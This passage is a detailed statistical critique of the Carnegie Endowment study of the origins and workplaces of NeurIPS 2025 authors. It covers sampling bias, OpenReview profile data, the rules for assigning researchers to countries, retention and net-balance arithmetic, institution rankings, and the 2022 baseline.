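If those percentages stayed the same but the first group made up 51% of authors instead of 57.4%, China's share of workplaces would be 0.51 × 68.7 + 0.49 × 2.7, or 36.4%. The American share would be 0.51 × 21.2 + 0.49 × 51.7, or 36.1%. China's lead would shrink from 6.4 points to less than half a point.

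This estimate is sensitive to small errors. Each one-point change in *The Economist*'s figure moves the gap by about one point, so even rounding matters. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* gives the figure as half, and at exactly 50% the United States would be ahead by 0.7 points. Sampling papers also introduces a margin of error. The people whose education *The Economist* could not trace may have been disproportionately Chinese, which would make 51% too low. The calculation also assumes that untraced graduates of Chinese universities are as likely to have stayed in China as traced ones, but the migrants who omit a first degree are a reason to doubt that.

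Even so, it is the only published figure that comes close to an outside check on the study's sample, and it points in the same direction as the guesses about senior and company researchers. China's true lead among NeurIPS 2025 authors is probably smaller than 6.4 points, and the two countries could be level. China's share would still have risen sharply, since 36% is nine points above the 2022 figure.

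However, part of that rise could come from the change in sampling. If the previous edition traced nearly everyone in its small random sample, it had more sampling error than the new one but less selection bias. Switching to a large group of people with complete profiles could raise China's share by a few points with no change in where anyone works.

Ma and Yang could narrow the uncertainty with modest effort by looking up 1,000 randomly chosen untraced authors by hand. If they found nearly all of them, they could estimate the gap between the two countries among all 25,677 authors to within about three points. This random sample would reduce the uncertainty more than adding several thousand people with complete profiles.

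The headline comparison could be checked more quickly. The study needs first degrees to work out where researchers come from and who has moved, but not to count how many work in each country. NeurIPS asked every co-author for current affiliations, and most papers print them under the title, so a count based on affiliations alone could cover nearly all of the 25,677.

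## How degrees and employers were recorded

The study recorded each traced author's first degree, graduate school and current workplace. Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee gathered the same three details for MacroPolo's first tracker, according to the Paulson Institute (2020). The study's national figures come entirely from the country label assigned to each institution.

A doctoral student's graduate school and current workplace are usually the same. A doctoral student who stayed at Tsinghua University after a first degree there therefore has Tsinghua recorded as undergraduate school, graduate school and current workplace. A professor's record may cover three countries and several decades.

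### Why the first degree stands for origin

Sheehan and Zhuang assign origin by undergraduate degree, which they call "a rough proxy for country of origin". Ma and Yang do the same. The degree is a practical choice because researchers list their degrees on web pages and CVs but seldom mention citizenship or birthplace, and most people start university in the country where they grew up.

The proxy misclassifies people who emigrated before university. 凤凰网 mentions Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of World Labs, who grew up in Sichuan and took her first degree at Princeton. The Carnegie definition would count her as American in origin. The proxy also misclassifies people who go abroad for their first degree, such as a student who leaves Shanghai for Berkeley at 18.

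MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), which analyzed NeurIPS 2018, tried to account for students like the one from Shanghai. It defined origin by the location of an author's high school where MacroPolo could find it, and by the location of their undergraduate university otherwise. That would still miss people who emigrated as children. The later trackers define origin by undergraduate degree alone.

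In 2020 MacroPolo reported that most international researchers at American institutions had first come to the United States for graduate school. This finding can't support the proxy, because MacroPolo defined "international" by the first degree. It counted anyone who came to an American college at 18 in the American group, so the finding doesn't show that few people move before their first degree.

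The errors probably don't cancel out. Many more Chinese students go to American colleges than American students go to Chinese ones, so 57% probably underestimates the share of top researchers who grew up in China. MacroPolo expected its own early figures to be skewed slightly in the same direction. Some of the 118 researchers in China with foreign first degrees are probably Chinese citizens who came home, so China may attract even fewer foreigners than the study implies.

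Degree data also can't support the label "foreign nationals", which MacroPolo's second tracker used for people working outside the country of their first degree. Under that definition, a French citizen who works in Paris but has a bachelor's degree from an American university would count as a foreign national in France.

### What an OpenReview profile contains

According to the *Fields* page of OpenReview's technical documentation, a profile contains names, email addresses, web links, areas of expertise, relationships with other users and a "history". The history lists affiliations, each with an institution, position, start date and end date. Degrees and jobs go into the same list and can be told apart only by position title. None of the main fields holds a nationality or place of birth.

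OpenReview requires users to enter at least one position in their history before it will save a profile, according to its guide, *Entering Institutional Data*. Each position needs a title, a start date, and the institution's name, web domain and country. Users can choose titles and institutions from a menu or type their own, and they leave the end date blank for a current post. The guide's example of complete information has one past entry as a doctoral student, one current affiliation and no first degree.

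NeurIPS asks for somewhat more than OpenReview does. Its *Call For Papers 2025* (2025) required authors to update their publications and current affiliations by the paper deadline of 15 May 2025, and warned that NeurIPS would otherwise reject their submissions without review. NeurIPS's separate conflict-of-interest policy (2025) asks for a history covering at least the last three years, and the conference uses only those three years to match papers with reviewers. Authors who finished their first degree before about May 2022 therefore didn't have to list it.

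Many of them will have listed it anyway, because profiles carry over from one conference to the next and some conferences ask for a full career history. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, tells authors to add all their previous and current positions. A vision researcher who submits to both CVPR and NeurIPS may therefore have a fuller profile than a theorist who submits only to NeurIPS, which adds to the bias from incomplete profiles.

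The entries get little outside checking. NeurIPS says that OpenReview activates a new profile automatically if its owner signs up with an institutional email address, and that moderation of other new profiles can take up to two weeks. A Stanford address is good evidence that someone is at Stanford now, but not that they earned a degree elsewhere ten years ago. Authors have a reason to be truthful about recent jobs, since NeurIPS may reject the papers of people who make false declarations to influence who reviews them. They would gain nothing by lying about an old degree, so errors there are more likely to come from carelessness than dishonesty.

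Profiles go out of date because researchers don't have to update them between submissions. A researcher who changes jobs in June and next submits a paper in January may appear under the old employer for seven months. Someone who adds the new job but forgets to mark the old one as ended appears to hold both.

OpenReview also lets users hide their profiles from the public, but anyone logged in to the site can still see them, according to its help page *I don't want my profile visible to the public*. Whether the Carnegie study used hidden profiles depends on how Ma and Yang collected the data, which neither the study's main text nor Stan's report describes.

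### From profiles to records

The Carnegie Endowment study's main text mentions only "AI tools", while Stan's report refers to "AI coding tools". That could mean that Ma and Yang used an AI assistant to write an ordinary program that sorted the profiles, or that they had a language model read each profile and assign the categories, which social scientists also call coding. A faulty program makes the same mistake on every similar profile, which distorts the totals but is fairly easy to find and fix. A language model's mistakes can be more scattered and harder to spot from a few examples.

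Either way, the software had to pick out the first degree from a mixed list of degrees and jobs, some with titles that users had made up. It also had to recognise different spellings of one university without merging universities with similar names, such as Tsinghua University in Beijing and National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan. Their web domains differ, so a program that used the domain would separate them more reliably than one that used the name. Campuses abroad are harder to classify. A graduate of New York University's degree-granting campus in Shanghai, for example, could be counted as American or Chinese in origin, depending on which country the profile gives.

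Neither the study's main text nor Stan's report gives an error rate or the number of records that people checked. Ma and Yang could estimate the error rate with little work. If they checked 500 randomly chosen records by hand and found mistakes in 2% of them, they would know the overall error rate to within about 1.2 percentage points.

Random mistakes would hardly affect China's lead of 660 researchers over the United States. If the software had put 2% of each country's researchers in the other country, the lead would change by only about 26. If the two countries were actually tied, the software would have had to wrongly place 330 researchers from the United States in China, or 3.2% of everyone traced, with no mistakes in the other direction, to produce this lead.

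Some mistakes would mostly favor one country. If the software mistook an old job for the current one, it would place people in countries they had left. Far more of the traced authors have moved from China to the United States than the reverse, so this mistake would usually raise China's total. But the study already places about 1,250 graduates of Chinese universities in the United States. For this error to explain China's whole lead, the software would have had to misplace another 330, or about one in five of all the Chinese-university graduates in the United States. Even a modest human check should have caught an error that common.

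### The earlier name-by-name research

In MacroPolo's early work, people looked up authors one at a time. For the 2018 conference, MacroPolo found that 1,087 of 3,824 authors had Chinese surnames, drew 69 of those 1,087 at random and researched each one's origin, graduate school and current affiliation.

Someone reading a researcher's personal web page can notice that the researcher left a job in March, or that a company's laboratory is in Zurich and not California, but this method keeps the sample small. MacroPolo put the margin of error for its sample of 69 authors at 7.8 percentage points. Its estimate of the share of Chinese researchers who stayed with American institutions after graduate school in the United States had a margin of 22 points, because it was based on 14 people, 11 of whom had stayed.

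For its 2018 analysis, MacroPolo looked people up by hand but still had to leave out some authors with Chinese surnames at Chinese institutions because it couldn't find where they had taken their first degrees. Those omissions would have made China's share too low. If OpenReview profiles now include those degrees, some of China's apparent rise since those early counts could come from better records, although the Carnegie study doesn't use the 2018 analysis as the baseline for its comparisons.

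### Rules for assigning a workplace to a country

Even with an accurate profile, assigning an employer to a country requires a rule. The main text of the Carnegie study doesn't give rules for the cases below. Ma and Yang kept to MacroPolo's method, so MacroPolo's notes are the best available guide, though MacroPolo changed some of its rules.

MacroPolo counted current graduate students at their universities. In 2020 it estimated that cancelling the visas of all international students would remove more than 60% of the top-tier AI students in the United States and nearly 20% of all top-tier researchers there, which implies that students were roughly 30% of the American total. If Ma and Yang did the same, their study counts a Peking University graduate in the first year of a doctorate at Stanford as working in the United States. They could publish separate figures for students and employees,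 since OpenReview records position titles.

Most interns were probably counted under their universities. NeurIPS tells authors that they should generally list internships in a different part of the profile, along with advisers and collaborators. A student from Beijing who spends the summer at an American company would usually list only the university in the career history.

A researcher's history can contain several current posts, meaning entries with no end date, and *Fields* lists nothing that would mark one as the main job. It is not known how the Carnegie study chose between them. MacroPolo's *Regional Dives*, a set of pages from its second tracker, ranked institutions by a "fractional count of authors", a kind of count that divides credit between institutions. The Carnegie study's country totals are whole numbers of people, which suggests that it counted each person in only one country.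 The choice of post affects those totals only when someone's posts are in different countries, as with a professor in Hong Kong who has a second post in California.

**Company laboratories abroad.** A researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory works in China for an American company. In 2019 MacroPolo counted such researchers under the country of the company's headquarters, and gave this laboratory as its example of an American affiliation. In a 2020 article, MacroPolo used headquarters for a chart of researchers at American institutions and physical location for a chart of where Chinese graduates had gone. By the second tracker, it was describing the staff of Google's London and Zurich laboratories as talent in Europe.

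Ma and Yang write of researchers "working in" a country, which suggests physical location, but their main text doesn't confirm it. OpenReview's records don't settle the question either, because *Entering Institutional Data* asks for the institution's country without explaining whether a multinational's employees should enter the country of its head office or of their own office. Two colleagues in the same Beijing office could therefore enter different countries.

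Whether the study counts researchers by location or by their employer's headquarters could decide which country comes first. If it uses location, and 150 of its researchers in China and 360 of those outside China and the United States work for American companies, counting by headquarters would give the two countries 4,024 researchers each. The 150 and 360 are invented, and counting by headquarters would also move researchers at Chinese companies' American laboratories to China's total. Still, 360 is only 14% of the researchers outside the two countries, and MacroPolo found that most top-tier researchers in Europe who work outside universities work for American companies.

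Recording employers by location is better for a study of migration than recording them by headquarters, because location shows where people live. Headquarters would make more sense for a study of which country's companies control the research.

In 2019 MacroPolo counted institutions headquartered in Hong Kong as Chinese. If the Carnegie study did the same, some of its 4,174 researchers in China are in Hong Kong, but the main text gives no separate figure for them. Excluding them would lower China's count to that of the United States only if there were 660 of them, or 16% of China's total.

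MacroPolo reported that 34% of the researchers with Chinese first degrees in its 2019 data were in China. Sheehan and Zhuang, using the same sample, put 37% in Chinese institutions. Both gave 56% for the United States. The gap in the Chinese figures is only about six people, and neither account explains it. It might also be due to Hong Kong, if one calculation counted it separately and the other counted it as Chinese.

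MacroPolo's regional pages list Taiwan separately from China, both as a source of researchers and as a workplace. Both charts group Taiwan with other smaller places under "others", so listing it separately probably has little effect on the totals. The Carnegie study's main text doesn't give its own rule for Taiwan.

NeurIPS authors had to update their profiles by May 2025, the conference took place that December, and the Carnegie study appeared in September 2026, so some authors may have changed jobs in between. It is not known when Ma and Yang collected the profiles, or whether "current employer" means the employer at one of the earlier dates. The start and end dates in each history would let them identify every author's employer on the same date, provided that authors had entered their moves.

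Yang Zhilin's first degree and graduate school are the same in any year's count, but his workplace has moved from the United States to China. He graduated from Tsinghua in 2015, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and was among the 100 Chinese researchers at American institutions in the 2019 sample. In 2023 he returned to China to found Moonshot AI.

Moves like this are uncommon enough that a year's delay would have little effect on the country figures. Ten of those 100 researchers went to work for Chinese institutions over six years. At the same pace, about 20 of the roughly 1,250 graduates of Chinese universities in the Carnegie study's American total would return each year. That would widen China's lead by about 40 people, because each would leave the American total and join the Chinese one. The pace may have risen recently, but it would have to rise a great deal to change the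 country figures much. A delay would affect rankings of institutions more, because people often change employers without leaving the country. Of the 87 researchers still in the United States, 41 were at companies by 2025, and many of the 87 had moved there from universities.

### Kaiming He's career as a record

The table shows which part of a complete profile each stage of a career would fill, with Kaiming He's career as the example, though he may not have been among the traced authors. According to 凤凰网, he now holds a post at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, alongside his professorship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

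| Stage of the career | Part of the record | Country by location | Country by headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree, Tsinghua University | Undergraduate institution | China | China |
| Doctorate in Hong Kong | Graduate school | China, if Hong Kong counts as Chinese | China, if Hong Kong counts as Chinese |
| Microsoft's Beijing laboratory | None, because the job is in the past | China | United States |
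| Professor at MIT | Current employer | United States | United States |
| Post at Google DeepMind | Current employer, if chosen over MIT | United States | United States for Google, United Kingdom for DeepMind |

Only the DeepMind entry could remove He from the American total. DeepMind is headquartered in London, so a program that used that entry instead of MIT and assigned the country by headquarters would count He in Britain.

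If a count had been made while Kaiming He worked for Microsoft in Beijing, his classification would have depended much more on the rule for company laboratories. He would have been recorded as a Chinese graduate who had stayed in China if the rule used the laboratory's location, or as one working for an American institution if it used the company's headquarters.

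## How the published figures are calculated

Every national figure in the Carnegie study comes from two entries in each author's record, the country where they earned their first degree and the country where they now work. 헤럴드경제 printed enough of the raw counts to rebuild the table that sorts all 10,280 traced authors by both countries.

| First degree from | Work in China | Work in the United States | Work elsewhere | Total |
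|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4,056 | about 1,251 | about 596 | 5,903 |
| United States | about 42 | 1,214 | about 113 | 1,369 |
| Elsewhere | about 76 | about 1,049 | about 1,883 | 3,008 |
| Total | 4,174 | 3,514 | 2,592 | 10,280 |

The exact numbers are published counts or differences between them. For example, 1,847 of the 5,903 graduates of Chinese universities work abroad, which leaves 4,056 in China. The approximate numbers are calculated from a rounded percentage and a rounded ratio, so they could be off by a few people.

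The Carnegie Endowment reports five measures that anyone can calculate from this table. "Graduates" here means people who took their first degree in the country.

| Measure | Calculation | 2025 values |
|---|---|---|
| Work share | People working in the country ÷ all traced authors | China 40.6%, United States 34.2% |
| Origin share | The country's graduates ÷ all traced authors | China 57.4%, United States 13.3% |
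| Retention rate | The country's graduates who work there ÷ all the country's graduates | United States 88.7%, South Korea 77.2%, China 68.7%, Europe 60.1% |
| Net balance | People working in the country − the country's graduates | United States +2,145, China −1,729 |
| Flow ratio | Chinese graduates working in the United States ÷ American graduates working in China | 30 to 1 |

China's 69% retention rate and 41% work share both count the 4,056 researchers who studied in China and work there. The retention rate is that number divided by the 5,903 Chinese graduates. The work share also includes 118 people from abroad, and is the combined number divided by all 10,280 researchers.

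### Retention rates

None of the five measures uses the researcher's graduate school, and this matters most for retention. Someone like Yang Zhilin, who returned to China after an American doctorate, counts as retained. Ma and Yang describe the rise from 57% to 69% as more Chinese researchers "staying put", but the rate includes both people who never left and people who left and came back. The difference matters for policy, because American universities would still be training these researchers and then losing them if the increase came mostly from returnees, whereas fewer would be reaching those universities if it came mostly from people who never left. The study recorded graduate schools, so its data could separate the two groups.

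The Carnegie study's 89% for the United States is easy to confuse with an earlier figure in this series. In 2020 MacroPolo reported that 88% of Chinese researchers who had finished graduate school in the United States stayed there to work. The 89% instead covers people who took their first degree in the United States, most of whom did not have to move from another country.

Europe's 60% retention rate is hard to compare with the rates for single countries. If the study treats Europe as one unit, a German graduate who works in Paris counts as retained, but a Korean graduate who works in Tokyo does not. MacroPolo avoided this problem on its regional pages by calculating retention separately for each European country. The Carnegie study also lists Britain separately from Europe as a workplace, so a French graduate who moves to London may count as a loss to Europe.

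### Net balances

People who studied and work in the same country appear in both halves of the net balance and cancel out, so the balance equals arrivals minus departures. This gives 2,300 − 155 = 2,145 for the United States and 118 − 1,847 = −1,729 for China.

Ma and Yang do not say in their main text which group of people the balances cover, but the percentages show that they are counts within the group of 10,280 traced authors. In the United States, 34.2% of 10,280 is about 3,516 people. Subtracting the balance of 2,145 leaves 1,371, or 13.3% of the traced authors, which matches the published American origin share. In China, 40.6% of 10,280 is about 4,174, and adding the balance of 1,729 gives 5,903, or 57.4%, which also matches the published share. If the balances covered all 25,677 NeurIPS authors, the same calculation would put the American origin share at about 26%, twice the published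 figure. A larger group with the same shares would produce larger balances.

This makes the raw numbers a poor guide to change over time. According to 헤럴드경제, the 2022 data included 1,460 graduates of Chinese universities, or 46.3% of the total, so that edition covered about 3,150 people. Its percentages imply an American net gain of about 840 researchers and a Chinese net loss of about 605. Both figures appear to have more than doubled by 2025, but they shrank as a percentage of everyone traced.

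| Net balance as a share of traced authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +26.6 points | +20.9 points |
| China | −19.2 points | −16.8 points |

The Carnegie Endowment writes that the United States "saw a net gain of +2,145 researchers in 2025". The figure covers moves made over researchers' whole careers, not just in 2025. A professor who left Beijing for an American doctorate in 1995 adds one to the American gain, and so does a student who arrived in 2024. The professor will add one again in every edition for which he or she has a paper and a traceable history. MacroPolo was explicit about this in 2020, saying that its stay rates averaged over recent graduates, mid-career people and veterans.

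The American balance could therefore stay above 2,000 in a year when more researchers left than arrived. Measuring movement requires looking up the same people at two dates, as the Carnegie Endowment did in 2025 with the 100 Chinese researchers from the 2019 sample.

A place can also do well on retention but poorly on net balance, or the reverse. South Korea's origin share of 5.7% is about 586 people, but 487 work there, a net loss. Europe's origin share of 6.4% is about 658 people, and 706 work there, a net gain.

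| | Retention rate | Net balance |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 77% | about −99 |
| Europe | 60% | about +48 |

South Korea keeps most of its graduates but attracts only about 35 people from abroad, too few to replace the roughly 134 who leave. Europe loses a larger share of its graduates, but more people arrive than leave. The European workplace figure excludes Britain, while the origin figure may include British graduates. If it does, adding the 312 people who work in Britain would raise Europe's gain to about 360. With or without that adjustment, more top researchers work in Europe than were educated there, although Ma and Yang describe the region as faltering.

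### Why China leads as a workplace despite its losses

Multiplying China's 57% origin share by its 69% retention rate gives about 39 of the 41 percentage points in its work share. The 118 people who work in China but have foreign first degrees supply the remaining point or so. Of the traced authors who work in China, 97% also took their first degree there; the equivalent figure for the United States is 35%.

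For any country, the work share equals the origin share plus the net balance in percentage points:

China: 57.4 − 16.8 = 40.6

United States: 13.3 + 20.9 = 34.2

China employs the most top researchers, even though the United States attracts the most, because China starts with more than four times as many graduates. The United States starts with only 1,369 and ends up with 3,514 after gaining people from other countries. China loses 1,847 of its graduates but still has 4,056 at home.

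The same table shows that only 155 of the United States' own graduates work abroad. If all of them returned, the American total would rise to 3,669, still well below China's. At its present number of graduates, the United States can close the gap only by attracting or keeping more people from other countries.

### What lies behind the change since 2022

The share of top researchers working in China rose by 13.5 points, from 27.1% to 40.6%. Over the same period, the share with Chinese first degrees rose by 11.1 points, and the share of those graduates working in China rose by 12.1 points. One way to estimate how much each change contributed to the overall rise is to multiply it by the average of the other share across the two years.

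Larger origin share: 11.1 points × 62.7% average retention = 7.0 points

Higher retention: 12.1 points × 51.9% average origin share = 6.3 points

The last 0.3 points come from slightly more researchers with foreign first degrees. Averaging is only one way to divide the rest between the two changes, because they reinforce each other. A higher retention rate adds more people when there are more graduates to retain. Depending on which change comes first in the calculation, the larger origin share accounts for 6.3 to 7.6 points and higher retention for 5.6 to 6.9. The split is close to even by any of these methods.

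All of this assumes that the 2022 baseline is correct and that the study traced Chinese graduates as readily as everyone else in both years.

The two changes contributed equally, and on these figures China needed both to take the lead. The table below resets one factor at a time to its 2022 level.

| | Work in China | Work in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 2025 shares | 40.6% | 34.2% |
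| If Chinese graduates had chosen workplaces as in 2022 | 33.6% | 40.3% |
| If Chinese graduates had made up 46.3% of authors, as in 2022 | 33.3% | 37.6% |

The middle row combines the 2025 origin shares with the 2022 workplace pattern for Chinese graduates, in which 56.6% work in China and 31.8% in the United States. The bottom row uses the 2025 workplace patterns for Chinese graduates and for everyone else, and changes only the sizes of the two groups. The United States stays ahead in both rows.

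The American share fell by 12.2 points, and a loss of Chinese graduates explains only about a fifth of that decline. The published text does not include the American retention rate for 2022, so the next table uses the 2025 rate for both years. This is a fairly safe assumption, since MacroPolo found in the 2019 data that about one in ten American graduates worked abroad.

| Working in the United States, as a share of all traced authors | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
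|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 14.7% | 12.2% | −2.5 |
| First degree from the United States | 17.6% | 11.8% | −5.8 |
| First degree from elsewhere | 14.1% | 10.2% | −3.9 |
| Total | 46.4% | 34.2% | −12.2 |

Nearly half of the American decline comes from the shrinking share of authors with American first degrees. Another third comes from researchers educated in third countries. India is probably part of the reason, as its origin share fell from 6.2% to 4%, and Ma and Yang report that a smaller share of Indian researchers now works in the United States. Tighter visa rules for Chinese students can't directly explain the drop in the share of American graduates, who don't need visas to work at home. Most of that drop occurred because another country's numbers grew faster.

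The table also weakens one of the Carnegie Endowment study's arguments. Ma and Yang call the United States a magnet for Chinese talent and point out that the share of its researchers with Chinese first degrees rose by four percentage points. On the figures above, that share rose from about 32% (14.7 out of 46.4) to about 36% (12.2 out of 34.2) because the Chinese-educated group shrank more slowly than the rest of the American group. The proportion of Chinese graduates who work in the United States is the better measure of how strongly the country attracts them, and it fell by a third over the same period, from 31.8% to 21.2%.

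### The 30 to 1 ratio

The ratio of 30 to 1 compares about 1,251 Chinese graduates in the United States with about 42 American graduates in China. The second number isn't in the published text, but dividing 1,251 by 30 gives it to within about one person. In 2022, the ratio was 46 to 1 and there were 464 Chinese graduates in the United States, which implies about ten American graduates in China.

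With ten people in the denominator, each of them matters a great deal.

| American graduates found in China in 2022 | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 8 | 58 to 1 |
| 9 | 52 to 1 |
| 10 (actual) | 46 to 1 |
| 11 | 42 to 1 |
| 15 | 31 to 1 |

Five more people in a sample of about 3,150 would have almost eliminated the fall from 46 to 30, and chance could easily have left them out. When a random sample contains ten people of some rare kind, the usual 95% range for the expected number is roughly 5 to 18. That corresponds to ratios from about 93 to 1 down to 26 to 1, which includes the 2025 ratio. Ma and Yang say that the balance of flows between the two countries "has reduced", and it may well have, but this ratio is weak evidence for it.

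Errors in the records would also distort the ratio, even in the larger 2025 group. If the software had wrongly listed just 1% of the American graduates working in the United States as working in China, the denominator would rise from 42 to 54 and the ratio would fall to about 23 to 1. Graduates of New York University's Shanghai campus who stayed in the city would also add to the 42 if the study counted them as American in origin.

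Some of the imbalance also comes from the sizes of the two groups. The count has 4.3 times as many Chinese graduates as American ones, so the ratio would be 4.3 to 1 even if both groups were equally likely to work in the other country. The remaining factor of about seven arises because 21.2% of Chinese graduates work in the United States, while about 3.1% of American graduates work in China. The flow is heavily one-sided in both counts and percentages, and no plausible error in the small number of American graduates working in China would change that.

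### The ranking of institutions

The study also ranks the 30 leading institutions. 헤럴드경제 lists the top ten for both years.

| Rank | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | Peking University |
| 2 | Tsinghua University | Tsinghua University |
| 3 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | KAIST (South Korea) |
| 4 | Stanford University | Shanghai Jiao Tong University |
| 5 | Carnegie Mellon University | MIT |
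| 6 | Microsoft | Stanford University |
| 7 | Meta | Google |
| 8 | Peking University | University of Science and Technology of China |
| 9 | University of California, Berkeley | Zhejiang University |
| 10 | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign |

KAIST, a science and technology university, was 15th in 2022. The National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th and Nanyang Technological University, also in Singapore, from 29th to 16th. ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the ranking.

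Sources differ on what the list measures. The Carnegie Endowment places KAIST third "in terms of producing top AI talent", which suggests the list measures training. Stan describes Peking and Tsinghua as the leading workplaces. 헤럴드경제 refers in its headline to institutions that produce talent, but says in the article that the ranking is based on the authors' affiliations.

The presence of Google on the list suggests that researchers were counted by affiliation, since Google doesn't award degrees and could not appear in a ranking of where researchers studied. *The Economist* ranked universities by where NeurIPS 2025 authors took their first degrees. According to 凤凰网, nine of the top ten in *The Economist*'s ranking were Chinese. Tsinghua accounted for 4% of authors, and MIT, the leading American university, for 1%. The Carnegie top ten has only five Chinese universities, and MIT is fifth.

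An affiliation ranking partly measures how many researchers an institution is training. If the Carnegie study counted students at their universities, as MacroPolo did, a university with hundreds of publishing doctoral students would rank high even if it employed few established researchers. Companies have no comparable body of students. Alumni would not raise a university's rank, since a KAIST graduate now at Google would count for Google. Describing highly ranked institutions as "producing top AI talent" is therefore misleading, and "employing" would be only slightly better.

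It is also unclear whether the ranking uses a fractional count, as MacroPolo's did in 2022. Suppose a paper has four authors, the first two at Peking University, the third at Google, and the fourth at both Stanford and Google. Four common ways of counting give different results.

| Method | Peking University | Google | Stanford | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions of a paper | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 1 |
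| Fractions of a person | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| One point per institution | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| First author only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With fractions of a paper, each author receives a quarter of a point, and the fourth author's quarter is split into two eighths. Google's score is 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375. With fractions of a person, each author is worth a whole point, which is divided only if that person has more than one post. MacroPolo's phrase, "fractional count of authors", could describe either. The last two methods come from rankings of ICLR papers that Lopushanskyy compiled. According to the Star, the better-known chart gave an institution one full count for every paper it appeared on, however many co-authors it had.

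The counting method affects which institutions do well. A paper with 13 authors at one company earns the company 13 points if the ranking counts people, but only one if it counts papers. A professor with six papers can earn their institution as many as six points if the ranking counts papers, but only one if it counts each researcher once. Counting papers by institution also favors institutions that collaborate widely, since a single co-author earns a full point.

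The Carnegie study's main text does not state which counting method was used. If each traced author was assigned one workplace and counted once, KAIST could have at most 487 people, the total for all of South Korea. Google ranks four places lower, so it could also have at most 487 across all its offices worldwide. This comparison would not be possible with a fractional count.

The changes in rank since 2022 are reliable only if both rankings were calculated the same way. A switch from dividing credit between employers to assigning each person one workplace would tend to lower Google's rank, because many of its researchers also hold university posts. Ma and Yang give Nanyang's 2022 position as 29th, but the chart in MacroPolo's second tracker covered only 25 institutions, so they must have had a longer version of the 2022 list or recalculated it from the underlying records. If they recalculated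 it using the 2025 method, Google's fall from first to seventh did not result from a change in how credit was assigned.

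## The 2022 baseline and the earlier MacroPolo counts

Carnegie's finding that China overtook the United States depends as much on its 2022 figures, 46.4% for the United States and 27.1% for China, as on its 2025 figures. MacroPolo's earlier count of the 2022 conference put the shares at 42% and 28%, and Ma and Yang don't explain the difference in their main text. The United States leads in 2022 on both counts, but using MacroPolo's figures would make the American decline smaller and reverse one of the study's minor findings.

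### How many people each count covered

MacroPolo began with two analyses of the 2018 conference. The first covered all 113 researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation. Ten were Chinese-born, and all ten worked at an American institution or were about to join one. The second covered the other papers, which had 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames. MacroPolo researched 69 of them and estimated from those 69 that about 955 authors were Chinese-born.

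The published margin of error, 7.8 percentage points, fits that estimate, because 955 is 88% of 1,087 and a sample of 69 gives a margin of just under eight points around 88%. The published margin is too small for MacroPolo's finding that 59% of the Chinese-born authors worked at American institutions. Only about 60 people in the sample were Chinese-born, so the margin for that finding is about 12 points.

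Two months later, MacroPolo's *China’s AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* (2019) extended the work to ten years of the conference. It estimated that 2,788 of the decade's 15,616 authors had studied in China and that 1,712 of those now worked in the United States. The estimate of those in the United States had a margin of 23% either way, so the true number could have been between about 1,320 and 2,110.

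The first Global AI Talent Tracker covered researchers from every country, using a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 conference. According to infoproc, MacroPolo chose papers at random and then took their authors.

MacroPolo's results page and the main press reports don't give a sample size or margin of error for the second tracker, though MacroPolo posted a separate methodology for it in December 2023. The raw counts in the Korean press report imply that the 2022 data in the Carnegie comparison cover about 3,150 people. The 2022 papers had an average of 4.66 authors, according to Voxel51's *NeurIPS 2023 and the State of AI Research*, which makes about 12,450 names on 2,671 papers. The 3,150 people would therefore be at least a quarter of that year's authors.

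MacroPolo's own sample may have been smaller than that. MacroPolo warned on its regional pages that the sample included fewer than 35 people from the whole Middle East. That would be at most 1.1% of 3,150, which seems low for a region that includes Israel and Iran. In a sample the size of the first tracker's, 35 people would be about 5%.

| Conference | People examined | How they were chosen | Margin of error |
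|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, oral presentations | 113 | All authors | None |
| 2018, other papers | 69 | Random, from 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames | 7.8 points (published) |
| 2019 | 675 | Authors of randomly chosen papers | 3.8 points (calculated) |
| 2022 | About 3,150 in Carnegie's comparison; MacroPolo's own number unknown | Random | 1.7 points (calculated for 3,150) |
| 2025 | 10,280 | Authors with complete histories | 0.7 points (calculated) |

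The calculated margins are for a share of 50%, where they are widest, and assume that each group is a simple random sample. They are therefore too small for 2019, when co-authors entered the sample together, and they do not account for the selection bias in 2025.

The trackers also had a smaller "most elite" tier. Ma confirmed on the Odd Lots episode *Inside the China-US Competition for AI Experts* that it consisted of authors chosen for oral presentations. Journalists sometimes confused the two tiers. MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China's AI talent pool* (2024) said researchers from China made up over a quarter of the world's top AI experts, while other coverage of the same tracker said almost half. The lower figure, 26%, is for the elite tier, where Americans made up 28%.

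A different "Version 3.0" of the tracker has added to the confusion. It appears on a website that hosted MacroPolo's articles in 2025 but whose operators now call it an "independent research platform". This version, MacroPolo Archive's *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, says that 11% of China-educated researchers stay in China, compared with 69% in the Carnegie study. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) has cited the 11% as MacroPolo's, but the site's 2026 pages are not reliable evidence of MacroPolo's findings or methods.

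### Two sets of figures for 2022

MacroPolo used charts to show the share of top researchers working in each country in 2022, and three later accounts give consistent figures. Sheehan and Zhuang give 42% for the United States and 28% for China. WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*, a reprint of the *New York Times* report, gives about 42% for the United States, and MIT Technology Review gives two-fifths for the United States and 28% for China. The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* reported that 47% had first degrees from China and 18% from the United States.

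| Share of top researchers | 2019, MacroPolo | 2022, MacroPolo | 2022, Carnegie | 2025, Carnegie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 18% | 19.8% | 13.3% |
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 46.3% | 57.4% |

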